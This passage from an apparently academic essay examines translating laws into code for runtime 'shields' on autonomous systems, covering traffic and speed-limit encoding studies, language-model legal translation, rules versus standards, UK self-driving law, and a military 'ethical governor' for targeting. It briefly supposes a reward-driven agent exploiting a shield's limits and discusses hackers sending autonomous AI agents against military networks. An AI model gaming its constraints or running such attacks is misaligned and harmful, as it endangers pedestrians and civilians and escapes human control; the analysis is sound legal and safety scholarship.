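| Obstructing | Whether a pedestrian has to stop, slow down or merely hesitate |
| Missing values | What to assume when glare hides the light from the camera |
| G | Whether "every moment" includes those when a police officer is waving traffic through |

Most of these questions have several acceptable answers, and recording the choice matters more than which answer the programmer picks. "Obstructing" is harder to translate. The programmer might define it as coming within three seconds of a pedestrian's path, which would turn a standard into a rule. The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed that trade in terms of its costs, and Schauer in terms of who gets to decide. If the programmer leaves the word undefined, the formula is faithful to the law, but whether an action counts as obstructing then depends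 entirely on the labelling function.

Enforcement also requires a choice about when to intervene. *REDriver* (2024) describes a system that checks Apollo's planned path against such formulas while the car drives, and corrects the path if a violation looks likely. It calculates the path's robustness, meaning how far the path is from breaking the rule, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. The threshold has to be chosen because no traffic law contains one. Many lawful paths have a robustness of 1, so a threshold of 1 or more tends to make the car overreact. In tests of a complicated traffic-light law, which used junction scenarios that reliably made Apollo break the law, the correction sometimes did not take effect.

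Even a complete set of formulas might not ensure lawful driving. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) argues that following the road rules that are easiest to formalize is not enough to comply with the law as human drivers know it. The remaining rules use vague terms meant for human readers, and many of them are irrelevant to a self-driving car.

### Fifty-two speed limits

A shield's designers could leave these choices to whoever wrote the code if the choices rarely affected the outcome. Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* using speed limits, which are about as clear as laws get. They gave 52 programmers the speed readings from one car on an hour-long commute and the speed limits on the route, and told them to write programs to detect violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct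 an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the readings came from a Toyota Prius, and the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point who had two weeks to do the work.

The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. They gave a third group a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed, and also explained it aloud.

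Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that, for the same drive, some of the programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The literal approach could give a typical driver more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route with at most two police cars on any given day. Students in the letter-of-the-law group were especially likely to find that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would.

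The programmers agreed about the limit and the car's speed but disagreed about whether a continuous stretch of speeding is one offence or hundreds, whether its duration matters, and how much tolerance to allow. Tolerance mattered in practice because hills pushed the car over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) adds that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

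A shield would avoid part of this disagreement because it slows the car down and issues no tickets, so it never has to count offences. It would still need a tolerance and a policy for hills, and it would apply them on every trip, whereas a police officer sees only a few. People sometimes want the machine to depart from the written rule. *Inside Baseball* (2026) identifies a deliberate gap between the clear rule for balls and strikes and the automated system that enforces it.

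### Lawyers at the keyboard

Unlike the West Point students, the participants in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) had legal training. They independently encoded the same provisions of Australian legislation over two weeks. Their code became significantly more similar when they first agreed on the key legal terms ("atoms"), but they still made a range of different interpretive choices. *Encoding legislation* (2023), a fuller account of the work, reports that checking the code by hand and by software for formal correctness also made the encodings more alike.

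Similar code is easier to maintain and review, but it can still be wrong. If two programmers agree beforehand that a delivery robot is a vehicle, their programs will match, and both will be wrong if a court later rules that it is not one.

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik et al., 2024) examined whether programs written from a legal text apply it correctly. Fifteen teams turned an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code, which mixed clear and indeterminate provisions, into a tool that tells users how the law applies to them. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, including those from teams with a legal expert. The tools tended to make the law stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors.

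The legal experts were upper-level law students, and each team had limited time, so a well-funded project with practising lawyers and proper testing should do better. Still, the tendency toward overly strict errors is worrying for a shield. Someone wrongly told by an adviser that she does not qualify can ask a lawyer, whereas a shield blocks her lawful act immediately. Real systems can also contain conditions with no basis in law. Escher and colleagues cite Colorado's benefits software, which asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word found nowhere in the legal texts.

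### Agreeing that a word is open

Translators might at least agree on which words need special care. Guitton and colleagues (2024) asked 26 people to mark the open-textured words in legal texts, and compared the annotators in pairs. The average agreement was 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

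Suppose two annotators each mark 100 words in a text of 1,000. If they marked words at random, they would agree on 82% of the words, mainly because both would leave most words unmarked. A kappa of 0.7 then corresponds to agreement on 94.6% of the words, with 73 of each annotator's 100 marked words in common, which is good for a task with no answer key. If the aim is only to flag clauses that contain an open-textured term, four annotators can give much the same result as 24.

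A shield's designers could use this with little effort by having four people read the law and flag the clauses that a program should not settle by itself. A high kappa would help to locate the open terms, but people who agree perfectly on which terms are open can still disagree about what they mean in every case. For example, every annotator would probably mark "excessive" in the ban on disproportionate attacks, yet two published formulas for that ban do not match.

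### When language models translate

Encoding law by hand is slow. By one informal estimate, a proficient coder manages four or five pages a day, and many burn out. Language models can draft an encoding in seconds, and researchers have begun to pair them with solvers, programs that check whether logical constraints can all be true together.

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4M, a system for Chinese criminal law. One model reads the case as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer, and each extracts facts and relevant statutes. Another model translates the results into constraints, which a solver checks for contradictions. If the solver finds one, it returns the smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold, and the models revise only those. On a benchmark of real criminal cases, L4M did better than several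 general models used alone, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4.

In the paper's worked example, a repeat offender had sold 2 grams of methamphetamine and six tablets of another drug for 1,000 yuan. The solver tried the penalty clauses from the harshest down and arrived at imprisonment for up to three years. A model acting as the judge then set the sentence at two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan. The real court had imposed 14 months and a fine of 11,000 yuan.

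Both sentences fall within the range that the solver derived, so the logic was correct, but it did not determine the sentence. The earlier step that supplied the solver's inputs had more influence on the result. For a small quantity of drugs, the range rises to between three and seven years if the circumstances are "serious", and the solver received that classification as an input. The formal facts also included the defendant's confession but left out his plea agreement and the compensation he had paid, which the defence model had listed.

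Wiles tested the January 2024 version of GPT-4 on a simpler task, translating single sentences into a formal logic of obligations. Three of the four translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong norm. One sentence required anyone who was blond or not wearing a tie to leave the room, but the program also required Alice to leave, though she was wearing a tie and was not blond. Another required a manager's secretary to write down the manager's obligations. A comment in the generated code stated that Dave was not a manager, so his secretary should have no obligation, but the code gave her one anyway. The last required a satellite to stay more than 200 km from the International Space Station. The program measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would have calculated a distance of zero for a satellite 400 km directly above the station.

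Wiles noticed all three errors only while preparing the paper. The test used one model in one session, with no repeated trials, and current models are far stronger and would probably get all four sentences right. Their translations would still need checking, however. A proof checker can confirm that a program satisfies a formula, because both are formal objects, but it cannot confirm that the formula means the same as an English sentence. To check that, people need test cases with known answers, and for an open-textured term the difficult cases are the ones without known answers.

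### "Stop a person"

Wiles also wrote a contract for Fluffy, an imaginary robotic guard dog. Fluffy must stop a person who comes within 100 metres of the home at night, must stay within 200 metres of the home, and may use its taser. In the program, the first duty is an if-then rule that returns an obligation to stop the person if the distance is at most 100 metres and the time is "Night". Wiles ran five scenarios, and all five results matched the contract. With a person 80 metres away at night, for example, the program returned the obligation to stop them and permission to use the taser. With a person 150 metres away, it returned neither.

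The contract's numbers are easier to translate than the rest of it. The contract refers to "a person", so the rule also applies to the owner walking home from a late shift. It permits the taser unconditionally, but the program adds a condition. Wiles points out that "stop" could mean warning the person, blocking their way or tackling them. The program returns the same symbol, Obligation[Stop], for all three, and the dog's control software has to turn it into a movement, so barking at the person and breaking their arm would both satisfy the formula.

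## What happens when a standard is encoded as a rule

Suppose the council adds a standard to its bylaw that requires anyone operating a machine in the park to use due care. A delivery company encodes this in its robots' shield as two conditions, that a robot must stay below 6 km/h and at least a metre away from any person. One icy morning, a robot travelling at 5 km/h slides into a pedestrian. A magistrate applying the standard would decide whether 5 km/h was careful after hearing about the ice. The shield let the robot proceed because a programmer had decided months earlier that 5 km/h was careful in any weather, quite possibly without thinking about ice.

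After the encoding, a programmer decides what "due care" requires when writing the code, rather than a magistrate when applying the standard to a case. The company's two conditions are not the law, so the magistrate can still find the company careless. But magistrates hear only cases about something a robot did. If the shield stops a robot from coming close enough to hand an inhaler to someone on a bench, probably nobody will sue, and the programmer's reading of "due care" will be final. Overly strict errors, like those in the bankruptcy tools, would therefore mostly go uncorrected in a shield.

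### Judges do it too

In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the US Supreme Court turned due care at railway crossings into something close to a fixed procedure. A driver who could not be sure whether a train was dangerously near had to stop and, if necessary, get out and look. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, seven years later, boxcars had blocked a truck driver's view, and a train hit him after he had stopped, looked and listened from his seat. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, since a train might arrive while the driver was climbing back in. The Court let a jury decide whether the driver had been careful.

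In *Rules Against Rulification* (2014), Coenen calls this practice rulification and describes several areas of law in which the Supreme Court has forbidden lower courts to do it. He illustrates the drawback with a ban on "unreasonable driving". If courts hold that any speed over seventy miles an hour is unreasonable, they will condemn a physician who drives at eighty-five even when the circumstances justify it.

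A driver harmed by a judge-made rule can challenge it in court, as Pokora did, and the judges have to give reasons for keeping or dropping it. A shield's rule changes when the company issues an update. The company may well act faster than the Supreme Court did, but it has no duty to hear the people its rule affects or explain its decision to them.

### Shields that learn

The claim about timing is weaker for shields that change after release. If the company lowers the limit to 2 km/h on ice after the accident, it still decides what "careful" means before the next robot moves, but it now knows more. More frequent updates shorten the time between coding and conduct but don't eliminate it.

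When a shield learns from examples, the people who label them largely decide what it allows. Suppose the company's staff watch a thousand recordings of robots passing pedestrians and mark each pass as careful or careless. Their labels influence what the shield allows even in situations they never saw, though the result there also depends on how the learning method generalizes. If no recording showed ice, it may be impossible to name anyone who decided that 5 km/h was acceptable on it. A 6 km/h limit written in code is at least easy to find and dispute.

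A shield could instead give a language model the council's text and a description of the scene, and ask whether the robot's next move is careful. Nobody has written down the answer beforehand, so "careful" gets its content when it is applied, much as it would from a magistrate. The claim about timing therefore fails for this design, but the claim about people mostly holds, because the company picks the model, writes its instructions and decides what information it receives.

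Lawmakers could make the choice themselves by writing the code. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* considers drafting tax statutes as computer code, so that lawyers and engineers at the tax program TurboTax would no longer have to interpret them, but it urges lawmakers to be cautious. Lawmakers would still be deciding in advance, but voters would know who was responsible.

### What a rule costs

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treated the choice between the two as a question of when to do the work of giving a law its content. Lawmakers who write a rule do that work at the start, by investigating the problem and settling on an answer. If they enact a standard, others do it later, each time someone figures out what the standard requires before acting or a court applies it afterwards.

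Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs nothing to write and 11 per use. After n uses, the totals are:

rule = 1,000 + n

standard = 11n

The rule and the standard have each cost 1,100 after 100 uses, and the rule is cheaper from then on. After 1,000 uses, the rule has cost 2,000 and the standard 11,000. Rules therefore suit situations that keep recurring, such as driving on a motorway, and standards suit rare or varied ones, such as freak accidents.

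If machines cut the cost of each use a thousandfold, to 0.001 for the rule and 0.011 for the standard, the rule needs 100,000 uses to recover its drafting cost. Cheaper application therefore favours the standard. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* reaches the same conclusion about automated legal search. But machines also apply the law far more often than people do. If 1,000 robots each check their next move ten times a second, they reach 100,000 uses in ten seconds.

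At that scale, mistakes matter much more than drafting or application. If a wrong decision costs 100 on average and the rule is wrong in 2% of cases, mistakes cost 2,000,000 over a million uses, while drafting and application cost 1,000 each. A standard that the machine misapplied in 1% of cases would save almost a million, even if applying it cost eleven times as much per use. When application is nearly free, the choice should depend on which form leads to fewer costly mistakes, and a designer can learn that only by testing both.

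Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed that content is. A rule can be long and detailed. The council could set 400 speed limits for different combinations of weather, slope and crowding. No cyclist would remember them all, but a shield could apply them easily. Some of the crudeness that people blame on rules comes from keeping them simple enough for human readers, which is unnecessary when a shield applies them.

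### Too wide and too narrow

A longer list still covers only what its writers thought of. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer explains why any rule will fit its purpose imperfectly. A restaurant's ban on dogs, meant to spare diners annoyance, is over-inclusive because it turns away quiet dogs and under-inclusive because it allows other sources of annoyance. The robot's limit of 6 km/h likewise blocks a harmless sprint across an empty lawn and allows 5 km/h on ice.

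People who apply an over-inclusive rule often make exceptions. A police officer may ignore a driver who is slightly over the limit, but the most literal of the West Point students' programs did not. Machines may also make under-inclusion worse. An agent that earns reward for fast deliveries has a reason to pass every pedestrian at 5.9 km/h and exactly one metre away, however frail the pedestrian looks, and the shield would permit it.

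Schauer would accept such errors because he sees rules as allocating power. His argument against exceptions works well for the robot, but it gives much weaker grounds for replacing the magistrate's judgment with the programmer's, because the programmer knows less about the particular accident and is not obviously wiser about care. The error rates also do not show whether a programmer could hold that power legitimately.

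The choice between a rule and a standard also favours some values over others. In *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976), Duncan Kennedy used the age of majority as an example. A fixed age keeps officials from judging each person's maturity as they please, but it excludes some mature young people and admits some immature adults. Kennedy argued that support for rules tends to go with individualism, the view that people may pursue their own interests within known limits and should bear the consequences, while support for standards tends to go with altruism, which expects people to make some sacrifices for each other. The delivery company would probably prefer the metre, and the man with the stick "due care".

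Kathleen Sullivan's *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992) shows that defenders of both rules and standards appeal to fairness. Defenders of rules want officials to treat people alike, and they value predictability, limits on official power, and policy made by legislators. Defenders of standards reply that cases that look alike may differ in ways that matter. They add that standards adapt as conditions change, give powerful people fewer loopholes to exploit, and make judges weigh competing interests openly.

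A shield provides only some of the benefits that Sullivan lists for rules. It applies the same test to every pedestrian. But pedestrians can predict the robot's behavior only if the company publishes the shield's conditions. The shield also shifts discretion from judges and police to the company's staff, whom voters cannot remove.

### A command for every situation

*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) predicts that technology will make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called microdirectives. Each command would be as clear as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard. For example, a driver would be told the lawful speed for the current road, rain and traffic.

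In the 1990s, Law & Liberty recounts, Montana replaced a speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The state's supreme court struck the law down because drivers could not tell what it required. An app that predicted what speed a court would consider reasonable might have told them.

In the park, a microdirective would be a speed limit that the shield recalculates every second. Suppose the goal is to balance delay against injuries. At speed v, delay costs T/v, because a slower robot takes longer, and injuries cost an expected Rv², because faster collisions are more harmful. The total is lowest when:

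v = (T / 2R)^(1/3)

T depends on the value of time, and R depends on the number of people on the path and the cost the designer assigns to an injury. If the best speed on a quiet path is 6 km/h, it falls to 3 km/h with eight times as many people. The proposal is attractive mainly because it adjusts the speed in this way, which a fixed limit cannot do.

Somebody still has to choose the cost of an injury. A company that set it at an eighth of the council's figure would double every limit, and a pedestrian could not tell from any single limit which figure the company had used. Legislators often enact a standard such as "due care" because they cannot agree on such a trade-off or have not thought about it, and the standard lets them pass a law without putting a figure on an injury. A system of microdirectives needs that figure before it can issue its first command, so an engineer will choose it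 if the council won't.

People also need to know the law before it applies to them. A company planning Friday's deliveries on Monday cannot look up limits that depend on Friday's crowds. A pedestrian who sees a robot go by at 8 km/h cannot tell whether it is breaking the law. Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), counted generality, publication and stability among the conditions for having a legal system at all, and a private command that lasts one second meets all three poorly. Publishing the formula and its weights would mainly help people with the time and training to use them.

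Encoding a standard as a rule also removes the argument over what the standard requires. Under "due care", the injured man and the company can argue about ice in front of a magistrate, whose reasons may guide later cases. A microdirective leaves only the question of whether the robot obeyed. Legislators have hoped to end such arguments before, even with codes that barred judges from interpreting them. But an app like the one for Montana depends on the arguments continuing, because it predicts what courts will decide. If courts stopped deciding new cases, its predictions would still be based on the opinions of judges who had never seen a delivery robot.

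Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) gives the present-day example of the notices copyright owners send under a US statute to have material taken off the internet. Software can match a recording to a song, but US law also permits "fair use", a standard that courts apply by weighing several factors. In 2007, Universal Music got YouTube to take down a mother's 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. She sued, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. Most people would have given up on the video rather than pursue it for eight years.

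Microdirectives look most promising where people agree on the goal and can soon measure whether it was met, as when a city times its traffic lights to shorten queues, and least promising where people disagree about the goal.

### "Careful and competent"

The UK Parliament chose a standard for self-driving cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so "safely and legally". The Act defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so each definition replaces one open term with another. The transport secretary must also prepare a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. Both Houses must approve the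 first statement. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

The developer of a self-driving car must still supply software that turns careful driving into braking distances, but the developer's version of careful driving does not become the law. Officials judge it against the standard before authorising the car, and can later suspend or withdraw authorisation, for example if the car commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test. A minister answerable to Parliament decides whether the developer's choices, such as how the car handles each junction, are good enough. A legislature could use the same arrangement for any shield.

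It works only if officials can tell careful driving from careless driving. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft principles for consultation. An earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. Respondents instead described behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and the department built its principles around these. One principle calls for "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" to avoid harm. A programmer will learn little more from that phrase than from "careful", but the list does show what officials intend to examine.

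The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out. Small trials would not produce enough data, a fair benchmark would be hard to find because safety varies between types of road, and collision figures would be available only after the decision to authorise. Great Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a fleet would have to drive roughly 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. The consultation cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo that covers 56.7 million driverless miles, less than a tenth of that distance. Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles, and Waymo reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

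Two vehicle authorities have found a way to apply the standard without reducing it to a number. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency has adapted the framework its examiners use to assess human drivers. The Dutch authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Both approaches rely on people experienced in judging drivers, which seems a better start than asking programmers to define care from scratch.

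The department set the required level at "equivalent" to a careful and competent driver, the lowest level the Act allows. Some respondents wanted a higher standard because machines don't get tired or drunk. Industry respondents correctly objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one, but nobody had clearly defined the lower standard either.

By late 2026, no vehicle had gone through the test. The transport secretary cannot authorise one until the principles take effect, and a minister told Parliament that they would go before it in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). A separate permit scheme for passenger services without a driver opened on 15 May 2026, but Uber and the British company Wayve did not use it when they began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September. They chose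 the older private hire rules, under which a licensed driver sits at the wheel and stays legally responsible for the car (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The cars still had drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes (2026, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers*).

The government can issue a driverless permit for London only if Transport for London, the city's transport authority, consents. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that the authority had promised to publish guidance on how it would decide, but had not said when.

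## Distinction: deciding who or what may be attacked

A shield that enforces distinction has to stop any attack aimed at a person or thing that is not a lawful target. In 2009, Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype of such a shield, the "ethical governor", for a simulated robot aircraft. It is much older than the shields for language-model agents, but its logic is simple enough to compare with the law line by line.

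### The ethical governor

The governor sits between the program that controls the aircraft and the hardware that carries out its commands. When the control program proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. Perception software assigns the target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and attaches a number for its certainty.
2. The governor compares that number with a threshold that people set for the class before the mission. If the number is too low, the aircraft may not attack, but it can try to get a better look.
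3. Sensor data, maps and mission orders become true-or-false assertions, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
4. The governor checks every active prohibition against the assertions. If any prohibition applies, it suppresses the attack.
5. It then looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If no order requires the attack, it suppresses the attack.
6. It compares the expected civilian harm with the target's importance, using a table of hypothetical values, and permits or suppresses the attack.

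When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the planning software so that the software or a commander can choose another action. The governor refuses by default, which suits distinction well because the norm never requires an attack. A mistaken refusal therefore cannot violate the norm, although it could leave soldiers unprotected.

Every step after the second depends on classifying the target correctly. Arkin and his colleagues described accurate identification in the confusion of battle as a major assumption of their research. They believed it would eventually be possible and assumed it in their demonstrations.

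### Soldiers at a funeral

In one demonstration, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where its orders allow attacks. The control program proposes to fire. The governor stops it because of one prohibition:

Prohibited if TargetDiscriminated and TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The formula bans attacks on any "discriminated" target near cultural property, where "discriminated" means identified with enough certainty. The law of war contains no such prohibition. Additional Protocol I prohibits acts of hostility "directed against" certain monuments, works of art and places of worship. Firing at soldiers beside a monument is not an attack directed against the monument, although the commander must still take account of any damage to it. The description stored with the formula is closer to the law, since it bans attacks on cultural property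 itself, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science.

According to a summary by RASHID International, a network that works to protect Iraq's heritage, the 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property forbids uses of the property "or its immediate surroundings" that are likely to expose it to damage. This rule restrains soldiers who might shelter beside a monument. The convention's separate ban on hostilities protects the property itself.

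The formula doesn't specify a distance for "near" or define "landmark", so the labelling function determines both. In the centre of Rome, a radius of 500 metres would put almost every street off limits. An ordinary cemetery might not qualify as a landmark, because the Protocol's article covers only monuments, works and places of worship that form part of "the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples". In the demonstration, the cemetery counted because the researchers had classified it as a cultural landmark.

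The formula also leaves out the law's exceptions. Article 27 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, whose principles the International Committee of the Red Cross regards as customary law, protects religious and cultural buildings "provided they are not being used at the time for military purposes". The 1954 convention allows a waiver for imperative military necessity, and a later protocol limits the waiver to cases where the property has become a military objective and the attacker has no feasible alternative. The governor's formula would stop the aircraft from attacking a sniper in a bell tower for as long as he stayed there.

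The governor's rule on hospitals has the same gap. Its description repeats the Fourth Geneva Convention's wording that civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances" be attacked, but the next article ends that protection if people use the hospital for acts harmful to the enemy and ignore a warning.

A programmer could add these exceptions as defeasible rules, with military use defeating the ban. The labelling function would then have to determine whether one soldier sheltering from the rain in a church counts as military use, and whether an alternative is "feasible".

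An army may reasonably ban more than the law does, and armies often do so in their rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. But the governor's record lists this ban's origin as "Laws of war", so an operator reading the report would wrongly believe that the law prohibited the attack. The label also affects who can change the ban. In the governor's design, the laws of war go into a long-term store that can be changed only with two people's permission, while rules of engagement go into a short-term store that changes with each mission.

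### What a camera cannot see

A camera can recognize a uniform or a rifle, but civilian status does not depend on either. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I defines civilians as everyone who does not belong to the armed forces or a few related groups. Combatants must normally distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack, so a uniform is good evidence that someone is a combatant. But a soldier who breaks that duty by wearing jeans does not become a civilian, and someone carrying a rifle may be a shepherd guarding against wolves.

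Combatants can also gain protection without changing their clothes. Article 41 protects those who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. As a formula, its test is roughly:

HorsDeCombat(x) if (InEnemyHands(x) or ClearlySurrendering(x) or TooBadlyHurtToFight(x)) and not HostileAct(x) and not TryingToEscape(x)

Raised hands may mean surrender or a signal to a comrade. A wounded man crawling away may be trying to escape or looking for a medic. The article covers anyone whom the attacker "should" recognize as out of the fight in the circumstances, so an army could not excuse an attack just by pointing out that its shield had not detected this. The governor has a branch that calls friendly troops to take a prisoner when a target has surrendered or been wounded, but the 2009 design does not explain how the software would detect a surrender.

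Civilians can lose protection, too. Under Article 51(3), attackers must spare them "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty does not define that phrase. In 2009, after several years of meetings with legal experts, the ICRC published its *Interpretive Guidance* on the subject, which is not binding. Under the guidance, a civilian takes a direct part only through a specific act that meets all three of these criteria:

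- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack. The harm need not actually occur.
- Direct causation: the act would bring about the harm in "one causal step", or is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated military operation that would.
- Belligerent nexus: the act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

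A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly takes a direct part in hostilities, while one who drives the same truck from a factory to a port does not. The truck is a lawful target on both journeys, but on the way to the port the driver's expected death counts as incidental harm. A photograph of the truck would not show which journey it was on.

Refugees who block a road while fleeing do not take a direct part in hostilities, even if they delay an army, but civilians who block the same road to help insurgents escape may be taking a direct part. The ICRC infers the purpose from the design of the act, because the experts agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably determine a person's private motives during combat. A shield would still have to determine why the crowd was there. Similarly, it would have to distinguish a diner using a phone to send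 targeting information to an air force from another in the same restaurant who is calling his mother.

According to the ICRC, a civilian who takes part in hostilities sporadically is a lawful target during each hostile act, including the journey there and back when it is an integral part of the act, and regains protection when the act ends. The ICRC calls this the "revolving door" and defends it as an intended part of the law, because past attacks do not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. Members of organized armed groups, by contrast, lose protection for as long as they have a continuous combat function. A shield would therefore need to know each person's history as well as the current situation. It could not determine from a photograph of someone who fought yesterday which of the two rules applied.

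The guidance claims that its three criteria permit a "reliable distinction". It also warns that its examples cannot replace an assessment of all the circumstances, and that nobody can list in the abstract every factor that turns preparation into participation. Both statements may be right if lawyers with full information apply the criteria, but they give little help to a programmer who needs a list of those factors.

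### An attack that continues while the attacker sleeps

AI agents have created a case that the causation test does not clearly resolve. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) compares three civilian hackers who attack an enemy's military networks. The first has a language model draft an attack program, then edits and launches it himself. The second uses an agent that proposes each step and waits for his approval. Saito and colleagues think the existing test covers both, because a person still makes the decisions that cause the harm.

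The third hacker gives a team of AI agents a goal, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in the network of a military logistics provider, and leaves them to run. Over the following hours or days, the agents choose the machines to attack, write the code and adapt to the defences. The harm is many steps from anything he did. His conduct is also hard to treat as an integral part of a coordinated operation, because no other person takes part and the details of the operation did not exist when he started it. Saito and colleagues conclude that the ICRC's test would classify his conduct as indirect, like weapons research and fundraising, even though he deliberately directed a system at a military target.

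Saito and colleagues distinguish him from someone who lays a mine. The ICRC treats mines and delayed cyberattacks as direct, however long they take to cause harm. They think this is because the person fixed the decision procedure in advance, whereas the agents generate their own. That distinction is plausible but not compelling, because a lawyer could reply that releasing a system designed to cause the harm is the decisive step, and that its later choices are only how it works. The ICRC's 2009 guidance was written on the assumption that people made the choices between an act and its harm, and it doesn't explicitly resolve the question.

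It is also unclear when the hacker's participation ends. If he goes to bed while his agents continue, he may be taking part all night, or he may have stopped when he closed his laptop. A shield would have to resolve this before it could determine whether he was a lawful target while asleep. Saito and colleagues found no documented case of civilian hackers using such a system in the war in Ukraine, but they judged the technical barrier low.

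They propose recording how much of an operation the person specified, on a five-level scale from a complete attack plan to a bare objective. Such a log would establish what the hacker asked for. Somebody would still have to decide which levels count as direct participation, and a hacker running the agents on his own computer would have no reason to keep the log.

### Wrong labels and disputed ones

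A runtime shield that labels a shepherd as a fighter because his stick looked like a rifle has made a factual mistake that a sharper image might correct. The status of someone who builds improvised bombs in a workshop is a legal question. The ICRC treats assembling and storing a bomb as indirect participation in hostilities, and planting or detonating it as direct. Its experts agreed on what the bomb-makers were doing, but remained divided over whether bomb-making by armed groups could sometimes amount to preparing a specific operation. They also agreed on what volunteers who act as human shields were doing, but not on when those volunteers take a direct part in hostilities.

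States disagree as well. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's guidance with the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which rejects the revolving door for civilians who repeatedly join the fighting. A farmer who has joined three night attacks on his own initiative and is now ploughing his field is protected under the ICRC's reading but may be a lawful target under the American one. Two allied armies that follow different readings could therefore need shields that return opposite answers from the same drone footage and records.

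Testers measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its labels with correct ones, but the "correct" label for the farmer depends on which lawyers supplied it. A shield that scores 99% against American labels has learned the American position, and it could score much lower against the ICRC's labels without making any new mistake about the facts.

Diplomats debating autonomous weapons are divided in the same way. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describe two positions. Some governments and experts think the only question is how far engineers can turn distinction into technical indicators, and the answer depends on the target and its surroundings. Others think distinction requires judgments of value and context that people must make, however good the technology becomes. A machine may well be better than people at telling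 a stick from a rifle, and armies could agree on a definition that covers the farmer and then program it.

### When half the alarms are wrong

When lawful targets are rare, most of the people a shield clears for attack could be civilians, even if the labels are agreed and the classifier is excellent.

Take a town of 10,000 people in which 100 are lawful targets. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of the lawful targets, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it clears 99% of everyone else. It correctly flags 99 fighters. It also flags 1% of the other 9,900 people, which is another 99. Half of the 198 people it flags are therefore protected:

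P(lawful target | flagged) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5

The same classifier's flags would be right 99% of the time at a front-line position where half the people are lawful targets, but only 9% of the time in a city with one lawful target per 1,000 people. For 99% of its flags in the town to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only one of the 9,900 protected people there, which means a specificity of about 99.99%.

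A second check with the same accuracy would also raise the share to 99%, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's. A check that uses the same camera may repeat the error of identifying the stick as a rifle. A different kind of information, such as a report from someone who knows the man, would be more useful.

The governor's certainty score can be wrong in the same way. If engineers calibrated it on images in which half the people were combatants, a certainty of 0.99 would be correct for those images. In the town, where lawful targets are much rarer, the same evidence would justify a certainty of only 0.5. The governor would still report 0.99, so a threshold of 0.95 would let the attack go ahead.

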